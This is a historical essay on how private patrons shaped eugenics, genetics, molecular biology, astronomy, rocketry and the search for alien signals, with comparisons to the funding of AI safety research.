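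The Eugenics Record Office cost a little over $1 million over 29 years, or roughly $35,000 a year, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*. Income from Harriman's endowment covered most of what the Carnegie Institution spent, so the institution could keep the office open cheaply. Closing it would have been awkward because the institution had accepted a formal trust, as a university does when it takes an endowment.

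The office trained field workers to interview families and record traits ranging from eye colour to "feeble-mindedness". Davenport then searched the family trees for Mendel's patterns. In 1919 he proposed that love of the sea, which was common in the families of naval officers, came from a single gene inherited in the same way as colour-blindness. He had no good way to separate heredity from upbringing, such as the stories a sea captain's son heard from his father.

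Harry Laughlin, who ran the office from day to day, turned this research into policy. He advised Congress before it restricted immigration in 1924, and he drafted a model law on compulsory sterilisation that several states adapted. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. The National Park Service describes the office's methods as flawed but says it gave eugenics institutional support and prestige. Some of that prestige came from the neighbouring station, which ran sound experiments on plants and animals. In 1921 the institution merged the office and the station into one Department of Genetics, which put Laughlin's campaigns and the station's experiments under the same name and director.

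Davenport retired in 1934. The next year the Carnegie Institution sent outside reviewers, who judged the office's records unfit for the study of human heredity and recommended that it stop its eugenic work. Laughlin stayed until 1939, when the institution's new president, Vannevar Bush, made him retire and withdrew the office's funding. The office had replaced "Eugenics" with "Genetics" in its name that July, and it closed on 31 December.

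### Morgan's flies

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University did much better science with some of the same patron's money. Fruit flies produce a new generation in about two weeks, so Morgan and his students could cross thousands of them and count the offspring. The closer together two genes lie on a chromosome, the more likely they are to be inherited together. One student, Alfred Sturtevant, used how often genes separated to measure the distance between them, and in 1913 published the first genetic map.

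The Carnegie Institution put Sturtevant and another of Morgan's students, Calvin Bridges, on its payroll in 1915 and let them stay in Morgan's laboratory. The group had already made its most famous discoveries, so the institution was funding proven work more than taking a risk. Its salaries let the two men study flies full time for more than a decade, at a university that would probably have wanted them to teach.

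Morgan came to distrust eugenics. In a 1925 book he suggested that social conditions might explain much of what eugenicists blamed on bad genes. The Carnegie Institution was paying both for experiments that showed how complicated heredity was and for an office that treated it as simple, and it funded both for another 14 years after Morgan's book.

### How Weaver chose fields, tools and people

The Rockefeller Foundation became a patron later, with a more deliberate plan. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), explains that for most of the 1920s the Rockefeller charities gave the strongest universities buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study, partly because critics already suspected that a rich family's foundation was a vested interest in disguise. From 1913 to 1933 the charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all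 of it in this way. But American universities grew so fast that the foundation could no longer influence all of science. In 1928 it decided to concentrate on research, and it gave its officers much more power to choose which research to fund.

The foundation's choice of biology depended a good deal on who was its director of natural sciences. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took the post in 1930, favoured basic research that would help agriculture and forestry. He resigned the following year, and the foundation's president, the physicist Max Mason, replaced him with a former colleague, Warren Weaver. Weaver had trained in mathematics and physics and believed that the future of the physical sciences lay in biology.

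Weaver started in 1932 with a plan that covered mathematics, the earth, the atmosphere and "vital processes", the physics and chemistry of living things. Mason cut most of it, and the trustees, whose income had shrunk in the Depression, removed earth science in 1934, which left only vital processes.

Within biology, Weaver looked for fields that had already had some success and where a moderate sum would bring visible results. He kept funding for embryology small because the field was already healthy and not yet ready for the new methods. Government and drug companies already supported nutrition research, so he paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins. Biophysics had few jobs and no agreed set of questions, and it would have needed new professorships and laboratories that the foundation did not want to fund. He gave most of his attention to biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, which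 fell between these extremes. Open Philanthropy later used very similar reasoning about neglectedness and tractability, though Weaver cared more about quick results.

Weaver also chose which tools to fund. He backed the ultracentrifuge, which the Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg had developed to spin solutions so fast that large molecules separate by size and weight. He also supported X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays, and the use of isotopes, unusual forms of an element that chemists can follow through a living body. These tools were expensive and few biologists knew how to use them, so a grant could make possible an experiment that nobody would otherwise have tried.

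At first Weaver relied on expert committees to find people, but as he grew more confident he sought out researchers himself. Few of those he funded in biochemistry were conventional biochemists. He preferred physicists, organic chemists and mathematicians who would work on biological questions. Notably, he did not fund the older leaders of American biochemistry.

He usually granted about $6,700 a year for three years to a specific project, often one that paired a biologist with a physical scientist. That is roughly $160,000 a year in today's money, about twice what a typical three-year project received in the 2015 AI safety competition. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects.

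| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

The programme had opponents inside the foundation's circle. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, led a panel that reviewed it in 1934. He thought it would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the sake of a grant, and suspected that some projects had won support because they fitted the plan. He also found it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct research in biology and medicine. One trustee complained that the foundation was investing in "remote futures" while civilisation was in danger, and wanted much of the money spent on studying crime.

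Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who had planned the 1928 reorganisation, conceded part of Flexner's point. "The possession of funds carries with it power to establish trends", he wrote, and he warned that trustees might choose badly even with the best intentions. But he kept the programme and asked Weaver to select projects more strictly. In the budget cuts that followed, the foundation abolished the general research grants that universities had spent as they liked, which gave Weaver more control.

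In 1936, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had produced more research of the same kind. He claimed a deeper influence only in certain cases, such as the chemist Linus Pauling's work at Caltech and the isotope experiments of Niels Bohr and his colleagues in Copenhagen.

The programme went through several names, including "psychobiology" while Weaver shared it with the medical division, and "experimental biology" after 1934. In 1937 Fosdick moved research on sex and hormones to the medical division, which left Weaver with the more basic work. He and Fosdick first used the term "molecular biology" in 1938, five years after the foundation began funding the work. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the programme ran until 1951, when government and industry were beginning to fund such research on a larger scale. Weaver planned the foundation's exit and turned its attention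 to agriculture.

### Who deserves the credit

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* says the foundation established the field "almost singlehandedly". Of 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 had received Rockefeller money, on average 19 years before the award. This is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because a funder who gives widely to brilliant people will have supported many future laureates, including some who would have done the same work with somebody else's money.

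Kohler sees Weaver as a new kind of manager, who brokered a working relationship between scientists and a private foundation in which each side had something the other needed. He thinks the choice of biology owed much to Weaver's preferences and was not inevitable. In a later book, which García Deister quotes, Kohler argued that Weaver cared more about helping people who worked across disciplines than about solving particular problems.

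In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay argues that leading scientists and their foundations deliberately steered biology towards a preconceived vision of science and society. Her first chapter is titled "Social Control". Weaver's own words support her. In a February 1934 report to the trustees, he asked whether genetics could become good enough "to breed, in the future, superior men", and whether people could bring sex under rational control.

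Robert Sinsheimer, a biophysicist, replied angrily in Caltech's *Letters* (1993) that scientists "don't think that way". He argued that molecular biology grew when it did because the necessary instruments became available, and that the structure of nature determined what biologists found. He added that people still remembered the period. But Sinsheimer joined Caltech's faculty in 1957, six years after Weaver's programme ended, so his memories are better evidence of what came later. He also overlooked how many of those instruments the foundation had paid for.

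Kay explains convincingly why the trustees agreed to fund this kind of biology in the Depression, but she is less convincing about what the scientists did with the money. Weaver wrote his most sweeping passage for worried trustees who wanted research to be socially useful, and within four years he had dropped the parts of the programme closest to human behaviour. In the foundation's best-known genetics project, George Beadle and Edward Tatum used bread mould to show that genes control chemical reactions in cells. Their experiment would have been much the same without Weaver's remarks about superior men.

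Pnina Abir-Am questions the foundation's importance, which Kohler and Kay both accept. As García Deister recounts, she argued in 1982 that the policy moved instruments from physics into biology, which she called a "colonisation" of one science by the other. This made the life sciences more molecular. But molecular biology became a separate discipline only around the 1960s, when governments had transformed science funding, so she considered the foundation's contribution to that discipline more apparent than real. Four other historians published replies.

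García Deister takes the criticism further and argues that historians have read a later success back into the foundation's plan from the 1930s. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a bacterium avoids making the enzymes for digesting milk sugar when the sugar is absent. A protein sits on the DNA and blocks the relevant genes until the sugar disables it. Historians have described this as the answer to one of the "fundamental problems" that the foundation had set out to solve. It is easy to make the same mistake with Redwood Research by assuming that its early grants were meant to produce its later work on AI control.

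Abir-Am is probably right that the foundation did not create the discipline, but she gives it too little credit. Max Perutz, a refugee from Vienna, studied proteins at Cambridge on Rockefeller money from 1939, before Britain's Medical Research Council took over most of the funding in 1947. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in his unit in 1953. Without the foundation's earlier support, the council might have had no group to build into a unit. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, similarly concludes that Weaver's funding played a vital part in creating the conditions for the discipline. He adds that the foundation helped many scientists who had fled the Nazis to settle in new countries, which may have mattered as much as any choice of research topic.

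The charge of colonisation also seems too strong. Rockefeller projects at Chicago and Utrecht went best when an active biologist was an equal partner, and the Chicago work slowed when there was none.

### The comparison with AI safety

Patrons behaved similarly in both fields, whether or not Gebru and Torres are right that AI safety's ideas descend from eugenics. Genetics in 1904 and AI safety in 2015 were both young fields with few funders, so a small number of appointments had large effects. When Weaver arrived, he turned the foundation from forestry towards molecular biology. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had a comparable influence when they advised Open Philanthropy on its first research questions.

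Staff at Coefficient Giving would also recognize Weaver's habit of seeking out researchers himself. Open Philanthropy worried about relabelled research in 2015, much as Flexner had feared that scientists would follow the money. Weaver's experience suggests that a grantmaker changes a field most when it supplies something researchers cannot get elsewhere. Weaver often supplied a machine. In AI safety, the equivalent would be access to the most advanced models, which companies control.

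Both fields borrowed prestige. AI safety used the fame of Hawking and Musk before it had many results. Weaver brought the methods and standing of physics into biology, along with physicists who could do the experiments. The Eugenics Record Office used the authority of genetics' real achievements to promote claims that geneticists could not support. AI safety faces a similar danger whenever a campaign or policy paper uses a careful experiment on a language model as evidence for a much larger claim.

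Donors' social beliefs mattered in both eugenics and AI safety, but the donors did not invent them. Davenport persuaded Harriman to support eugenics, and her funding for it outlasted his scientific reputation. Yudkowsky and Bostrom likewise wrote about the dangers of AI before most of the field's patrons had taken an interest. Harriman's gift shows that money, especially an endowment, can sustain an idea long after the evidence has turned against it.

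Geneticists could discover their patrons' mistakes by repeating experiments. Anyone who doubted Morgan could breed the same flies and count them again. The record office survived so long partly because it studied people, on whom it could not run breeding experiments, and relied on family stories that outsiders could not easily check. AI safety falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can repeat an experiment on an existing model if they have access to it. But Burden and colleagues (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the gravest risks are more likely to come from future systems, which nobody can yet test. Patrons may therefore not find out for years that they are wrong about those systems, or may be unable to prove in time that they are right.

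The patrons' business interests also differed. Carnegie made his money in steel, Harriman's husband in railways and Rockefeller in oil, and none of them owned a company that made new organisms. A discovery about fruit flies could not change the value of their shares, so genetics offers no precedent for the conflict of interest that AI safety donors have when they own shares in AI companies.

### What AI safety's funders learned from other fields

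Open Philanthropy studied how earlier patrons built new fields, but genetics was not among its cases. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy had hired from MIRI in 2015, examined eight cases in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017): bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, and American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

His main conclusion was that funders can often make an academic field grow by obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. AI safety's patrons have paid for much the same things. The report appeared in April 2017, too late to inspire the first grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley.

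Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) were more of a warning. Muehlhauser found that their advocates appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists became hostile, which plausibly stunted both cryonics and nanotechnology. AI safety had come close to the same trouble in 2014, and the open letter and academic grants of 2015, two years before his report, were a sensible way to avoid it.

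Muehlhauser credited the success of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, to decades of spending on academic work. He doubted that the method would work as well for ideas that do not serve a rich group of funders. It is unclear whether it would work for research that might lead governments to restrict AI companies, since some of the patrons of that research could lose money if it succeeded.

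Open Philanthropy also reviewed a casebook of 100 of the most successful foundation projects since 1900, and wished there were more to read on the subject. A casebook of successes can show that a method has worked, but not how often it has failed. The Eugenics Record Office also had a committed donor, an energetic director, trained staff and influence in Congress. A grantmaker who reads only about successes would not learn that these advantages can help a bad idea as much as a good one.

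## Patrons of astronomy, rocketry and the search for alien signals

Rich Americans also funded astronomy and rocketry long before public agencies took much interest in either, and they funded the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) after Congress stopped doing so. SETI has the most in common with AI safety, because its researchers look for something that may not exist and politicians have mocked them for it.

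### The great telescopes

In 1825 President John Quincy Adams asked Congress for a national observatory. Congress refused, and according to The Space Review, private donors paid for most of the observatories built in the following decades. At first, citizens pooled their money. In Cincinnati in the 1840s, $25 bought a membership in the local astronomical society, whose members paid for one of the largest telescopes in the world but had no money left for research.

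Single donors later took over funding large telescopes. James Lick, the richest man in California, left 17.5% of his estate to build the world's largest telescope, on condition that he be buried under it. Charles Yerkes, a widely despised Chicago financier, paid for a larger one. The astronomer George Ellery Hale helped persuade Yerkes, then persuaded the Carnegie Institution to fund the Mount Wilson Observatory and a Rockefeller charity to fund Palomar.

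The NASA economist Alexander MacDonald (2018), in *The Long Space Age*, converted the costs into 2015 dollars in two ways. One adjusts for production workers' pay. The other calculates what a donor would have had to spend in 2015 to match the same share of the American economy.

| Observatory | Year in MacDonald's list | Cost at the time | Adjusted for workers' pay | Same share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
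| Lick | 1876 | $700,000 | $188 million | $1.51 billion |
| Yerkes | 1895 | $349,000 | $85 million | $400 million |
| Mount Wilson | 1910 | $1.45 million | $253 million | $775 million |
| Palomar | 1928 | $6.55 million | $386 million | $1.2 billion |

The year given for Lick is the year of his bequest, not an opening date. The Planetary Society (2026) dates his great telescope to 1888.

The last column is a good guide to how prominent these patrons were in their own time, but it overstates what their money bought, because the economy has grown much faster than pay. The $1,200 that Yale's observatory cost in 1828 is equivalent to $24.1 million as a share of the economy, but $764,000 relative to workers' pay.

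MacDonald's full list has 40 observatories and endowments between 1820 and 1940. Their combined funding comes to $9.7 billion when adjusted by share of the economy, or $1.6 billion when adjusted by wages. Private donors supplied 96.6% of the larger total, and the four observatories in the table account for two-fifths of it. A handful of fortunes therefore dominated astronomy, much as a handful now dominate AI safety.

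The American economy has grown by about three-quarters in dollar terms since 2015, which would make Lick's bequest worth roughly $2.6 billion today. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2024 to 2026 total a little over $1.5 billion, which is a large sum, but private donors have spent on this scale before.

Money for astronomy bought more durable assets, though. In the 1850s the University of Mississippi ordered a lens for what would have been the world's largest refractor (a telescope that gathers light with a lens). The Civil War ended the project, and a Chicago society hurried to buy the unclaimed lens. The lens at Yerkes Observatory also came on the market after a property crash in Los Angeles. AI safety grants mostly pay for people's time and computing, so the organisations that lost FTX's support had no comparable asset for a new patron to buy.

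Donors and astronomers quarrelled over control. The patrons of the Dudley Observatory in Albany built it before consulting any scientists, who then disagreed with the patrons' choice of instruments. The conflict ended with two of the scientists barricaded inside. Elsewhere, astronomers mostly decided what to observe, since few donors had opinions about it.

Percival Lowell, who came from a wealthy Boston family, spent about a quarter of his yearly income on his own observatory and wrote popular books arguing that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars. Other astronomers could check this with their own telescopes, and many saw no canals. Spacecraft photographs later confirmed that there were none. Lowell's observatory still became a serious institution, and its staff discovered Pluto.

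Private donors continued to fund astronomy when public money arrived after the Second World War. In *National Observatories*, the historian Patrick McCray (2004) contrasts optical astronomy with nuclear physics, where private support did not last in the same way. An editorial in Physics Today suggests that donors also helped other sciences, because an agency that does not have to buy a giant telescope can spend the money on something else, such as a gravitational-wave detector. AI safety has had a similar mixture of private and public funders since 2023.

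### What Lindbergh's word was worth

In 1916, before he had a famous friend to support him, Robert Goddard, who taught physics at Clark University in Massachusetts, wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for help with a rocket that could reach the upper atmosphere. Charles Abbot, a respected scientist and the Smithsonian's assistant secretary, judged the work "sound and ingenious", according to NASA, and the Smithsonian gave Goddard $5,000 the following January.

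The Smithsonian then published Goddard's study of how rockets might reach extreme altitudes, and newspapers eagerly reported the idea of a flight to the Moon. On 13 January 1920, a New York Times editorial mocked him for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum, claiming that it would have nothing to push against. Goddard was right, because a rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards. He tried to use the publicity to raise donations, but he promised too much and the attention faded.

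Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926. Three years later Charles Lindbergh, famous worldwide for his solo flight across the Atlantic, read about the work and went to see him. Lindbergh brought Goddard's case to a meeting in a Washington apartment. Abbot attended, along with the head of the Carnegie Institution, the chief of the weather bureau and two astronomers from Mount Wilson. The Carnegie Institution gave Goddard $5,000.

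Lindbergh had more success with Daniel Guggenheim, who had made his fortune in mining. Guggenheim and his son Harry knew Lindbergh through the fund they ran to promote aviation, according to New Mexico History's *Goddard, Robert Hutchings*. In 1930 Daniel Guggenheim agreed to give $50,000, more than twice what Goddard had received from all private sources between 1917 and 1929.

The Guggenheims' support totaled $191,500 by MacDonald's figures. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space* gives $188,500, and the difference equals a last grant of $3,000 in 1941. The money let Goddard leave teaching and move to Roswell, New Mexico, where he made 48 flight tests and developed gyroscopic steering and fuel pumps. But he received only $2,750 in 1932 and 1933 combined, and went back to Roswell in 1934 when the family's foundation resumed its support.

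American Heritage's *God Pity One Dream Man* reports that Goddard received more funding for a single project than any other American scientist before the Second World War. Yet none of his rockets rose above 9,000 feet, and the armed forces pushed him aside when they began serious experiments. NASA Earth Observatory describes his work as "virtually ignored" in the United States.

Goddard was partly to blame. He seldom published, refused to collaborate and worked with a few hired technicians. Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man* describes a concern for secrecy that "bordered on the paranoid". He did publish one progress report, in 1936, but his most influential work was an early study that appeared ten years before Guggenheim began funding him. Aerospace America's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze* credits that study with encouraging rocket societies in several countries and inspiring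 Wernher von Braun in Germany.

Lindbergh's endorsement brought Goddard money and time, but it did not win over the profession. Abbot, the scientist who mattered most at the Washington meeting, had believed in Goddard since 1916. Other researchers had not seen Goddard's results, so they had little basis for changing their minds.

Philanthropy Roundtable argues that without the Guggenheims' support for Goddard and for university aeronautics, the United States might have fallen behind in aerospace. It notes that the government later paid Goddard's widow and the Guggenheim foundation a record settlement for the use of his patents. The settlement is good evidence that later rockets contained devices he had patented, but engineers could have reinvented them without reading his work. The American space programme also relied heavily on von Braun's team, which moved to the United States after the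 war.

Von Braun's career also suggests the limits of private funding. His rocket reached 1.7 kilometres in 1934, and the German military responded with massive funding. When one of Goddard's rockets reached 2.3 kilometres, his backers encouraged him to go higher on the same budget. In 1942 and 1943 the American forces gave Goddard about $205,000, more than the Guggenheims had given him in eleven years. Salter (2017), reviewing *The Long Space Age*, finds Goddard the hardest case to reconcile with MacDonald's argument that private initiative was important, because so much of Goddard's money came from the military.

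Musk did for AI safety roughly what Lindbergh did for Goddard. He was a celebrity from a neighbouring field who brought money to a subject that a few experts already supported. His gift had more effect on other researchers than Guggenheim's support for Goddard did, because it was divided among many teams, often at universities where people publish, whereas Goddard did not want to share his work. A patron who wants to build a field, and not only fund an invention, would do well to require grantees to publish. That is harder in AI safety when the most important experiments use models that only their developer can examine.

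### Searching under ridicule

Radio astronomers began listening for other civilisations in about 1960. In the early 1970s Barney Oliver, a vice-president of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, led a study commissioned by NASA of the largest useful search. The design had up to a thousand large dishes and would have cost more than $10 billion. Kellermann (2023, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*) thinks the design left a lasting impression that any realistic search would be ruinously expensive.

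NASA eventually planned a much smaller programme, costing $108 million over ten years. A congressman called it a "ridiculous luxury" before it began observing in October 1992. In September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan complained that NASA had "yet to bag a single little green fellow", and Congress cancelled the programme.

The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, sought the $7.3 million it needed to continue until mid-1995. It raised $4.4 million within three months, according to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*. William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft each gave about $1 million. Oliver's connection with Hewlett and Packard probably helped, and his estate later gave more than $10 million.

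The rescued search examined about 800 stars between 1995 and 2004, entirely on private money, according to the SETI Institute. Allen also gave more than $30 million for a telescope array in northern California. Design and prototypes used most of it, so the institute built only 42 of 350 planned dishes. In 2011 the dishes stood idle for lack of operating funds, ABC7 News reported in *SETI loses funding, hunt for extraterrestrials on hold*. A bequest from another technology founder, Franklin Antonio, has since paid for much of the array's refurbishment.

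Donors saved the search for alien signals, but they did not establish it as a field in universities. In *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019), the astronomer Jason Wright counted only five people who had ever received an American doctorate in the physical sciences mainly for work on SETI. A bibliography of the whole field had fewer than 2,000 entries, of which 66 had more than 20 citations.

Wright's explanation is that philanthropists paid for searches outside universities, whereas the National Science Foundation (NSF) expects its grants to train students. Four of the five doctorates came from one Harvard professor, Paul Horowitz, which suggests that where the money goes matters as much as who gives it. If Wright's explanation is correct, AI safety may face the same problem, since its largest private grants have moved from universities to non-profits. But it has some protection that SETI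 lacked, because companies hire its graduates and students are eager to join.

The donors' choices also affected the research agenda. Wright's three largest gifts, from Oliver, Allen and Yuri Milner, went mostly to radio searches. Almost nobody funded searches for alien artefacts in the solar system. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), a later review, attributes the past narrowness of the field's research mainly to "insufficient and narrow funding", not to a lack of imagination among researchers.

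### Milner's $100 million and the return of public money

Milner, a Russian-born investor who had made billions from early stakes in Facebook and Twitter, announced Breakthrough Listen at the Royal Society in London on 20 July 2015. He promised $100 million over ten years. Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, both of whom had publicly backed Cambridge's existential-risk centre, joined him on stage.

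Milner had also organised an open letter from leading scientists, according to Physics Today's *SETI gets a $100 million boost from philanthropy* (2015). Hawking's fame helped with publicity, but the project gained its scientific standing by paying $2 million a year for time on the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia, whose public funding was in doubt, and by promising to share its data with other astronomers.

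Frank Drake, who made the first radio search, hoped this would help astronomers' careers. In The Space Review's *A funding breakthrough for SETI*, he said that "you don't get pay raises when you don't produce results", so astronomers needed to combine SETI with conventional work. Breakthrough Listen has largely followed his advice. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, count more than 200 papers, many of them on natural objects such as pulsars and fast radio bursts (brief, powerful flashes from distant galaxies). The programme now belongs to Oxford's astrophysics department.

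Public funding returned much more slowly. Margot (2026) found in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that NASA made 11 grants for such research between 1994 and 2024, totaling $4.19 million. That is 0.0007% of the agency's inflation-adjusted budget and about one twenty-fourth of what Milner pledged.

Private money may even have given NASA an excuse not to fund SETI. Its 2015 astrobiology strategy described traditional SETI as "well-funded by private sources". Wright (2018) objected in *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* that Breakthrough Listen was spending far less than the announced sum. The director of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico also feared losing public funding if he accepted Milner's.

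Fear of Congress was probably the stronger reason, because NASA had avoided SETI for more than 20 years before Milner appeared. Wright reports that Bryan had quietly threatened the agency's whole budget if the search returned. The astronomer Jill Tarter says in Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter* that the NSF went further and explicitly banned SETI in its call for proposals.

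A new name seems to have helped the search for alien signals. In 2007 Tarter began to call its targets "technosignatures", by analogy with the "biosignatures" that NASA already looked for. In 2018 a NASA official said the new term "doesn't provoke as many antibodies", and lawmakers proposed $20 million over two years for the work. The proposal did not become law, but NASA opened two of its grant programmes to the subject, then tightened the rules of one in 2022. Penn State, which founded a SETI centre in 2020, later won a $480,000 NASA grant for a project led by a doctoral student.

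AI safety recovered from ridicule much faster than the search for alien signals. Eight years after Musk's gift, the British and American governments had their own AI safety institutes. ChatGPT had given officials an existing system to worry about, whereas researchers have still found no alien signal to show Congress. The patrons' skill had little to do with the difference.

### A silent sky and a quiet year

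Donors have kept SETI going for three decades without a discovery, though its researchers have learned from the null results. Jean-Luc Margot's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has used the Green Bank telescope to check about 70,000 stars for narrowband signals, which span too narrow a range of frequencies for any natural source to produce. The group detected about 100 million candidates and traced all of them to human technology.

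Suppose that astronomers examine *n* stars and find nothing. They can then be 95% confident that the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is below

(1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / (*ηD*)

Here *η* is the chance that the software detects a signal, and *D* is the fraction of the time that the transmitter points at Earth. If both are close to 1, the limit is about 3/*n*. For example, if a search of 3,000 stars finds no signal, probably fewer than one star in 1,000 has such a transmitter. Margot's limit is 6.3 in 100,000 for stars within 20,000 light years, if their transmitters are powerful enough and always on.

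Outsiders can also test the assumptions. Margot's group planted 10,000 artificial signals in its data, and its software found 94% of them. When the group imitated a widely used method that averages the data first, the software found only 25.3% of signals whose frequency drifted at a moderate rate, and 5.7% of those that drifted fastest. A search that finds 25.3% of signals supports a limit almost four times weaker than one that finds them all. Margot therefore argues that his searches outperform Breakthrough Listen's early surveys on the same telescope. He is a competitor, but others can check his claim by repeating the test. His group depends mainly on modest private gifts, so having a rich patron did not settle the dispute in Breakthrough Listen's favor.

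Breakthrough Listen has also checked its own findings. A promising signal in its observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, passed every filter the team then had. The researchers went back through the data, found similar signals from when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human.

The same arithmetic provides little reassurance about AI. If each year without a catastrophe counts as one star with no detected signal, ten such years rule out only an annual risk above about 26%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because next year's AI systems will differ from last year's, whereas one batch of stars is much like another. For extinction, the record is also biased, because people can only count years they have survived.

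Researchers who study asteroid impacts have faced the same "giggle factor" as SETI, according to *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017). Their forecasts of catastrophe can still be checked, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and anyone with the measurements can calculate whether it will hit the Earth. AI safety researchers have no agreed equations of that kind, and outsiders often lack the access they would need to repeat tests of a model. Rivals therefore have fewer ways to prove a patron wrong, so patrons' beliefs carry more weight in AI safety than Lowell's did in astronomy.

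### The fields that vanished

Astronomy, rocketry and SETI all survived, as did the molecular biology that the Rockefeller programme supported, so they are a biased sample. Historians seldom write about fields that disappeared, and the papers of those fields are less likely to reach an archive.

The effect can be large. If patrons backed 100 new fields and 20 survived, but historians wrote about 18 of the survivors and only four of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 82% (18 of 22) instead of the true 20%.

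Some such failures are on record. In an earlier lecture, also called *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2014) described the Harvest Moon project of 1970 to 1972, a plan to send leftover Apollo equipment to the Moon with a small telescope and a garden under a plastic dome. Barbara Marx Hubbard, the heiress to a toy fortune, supported the project, and a senior congressman introduced a resolution asking NASA to donate the hardware, but it never flew.

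Harvest Moon was a single project, and nobody seems to have systematically studied whole fields that died out after patrons funded them. Old foundations' grant lists would be a good place to start, because officers drew them up before they knew which subjects would last. A researcher could follow every new field on such a list for 50 years and count how many still had journals, students and posts.
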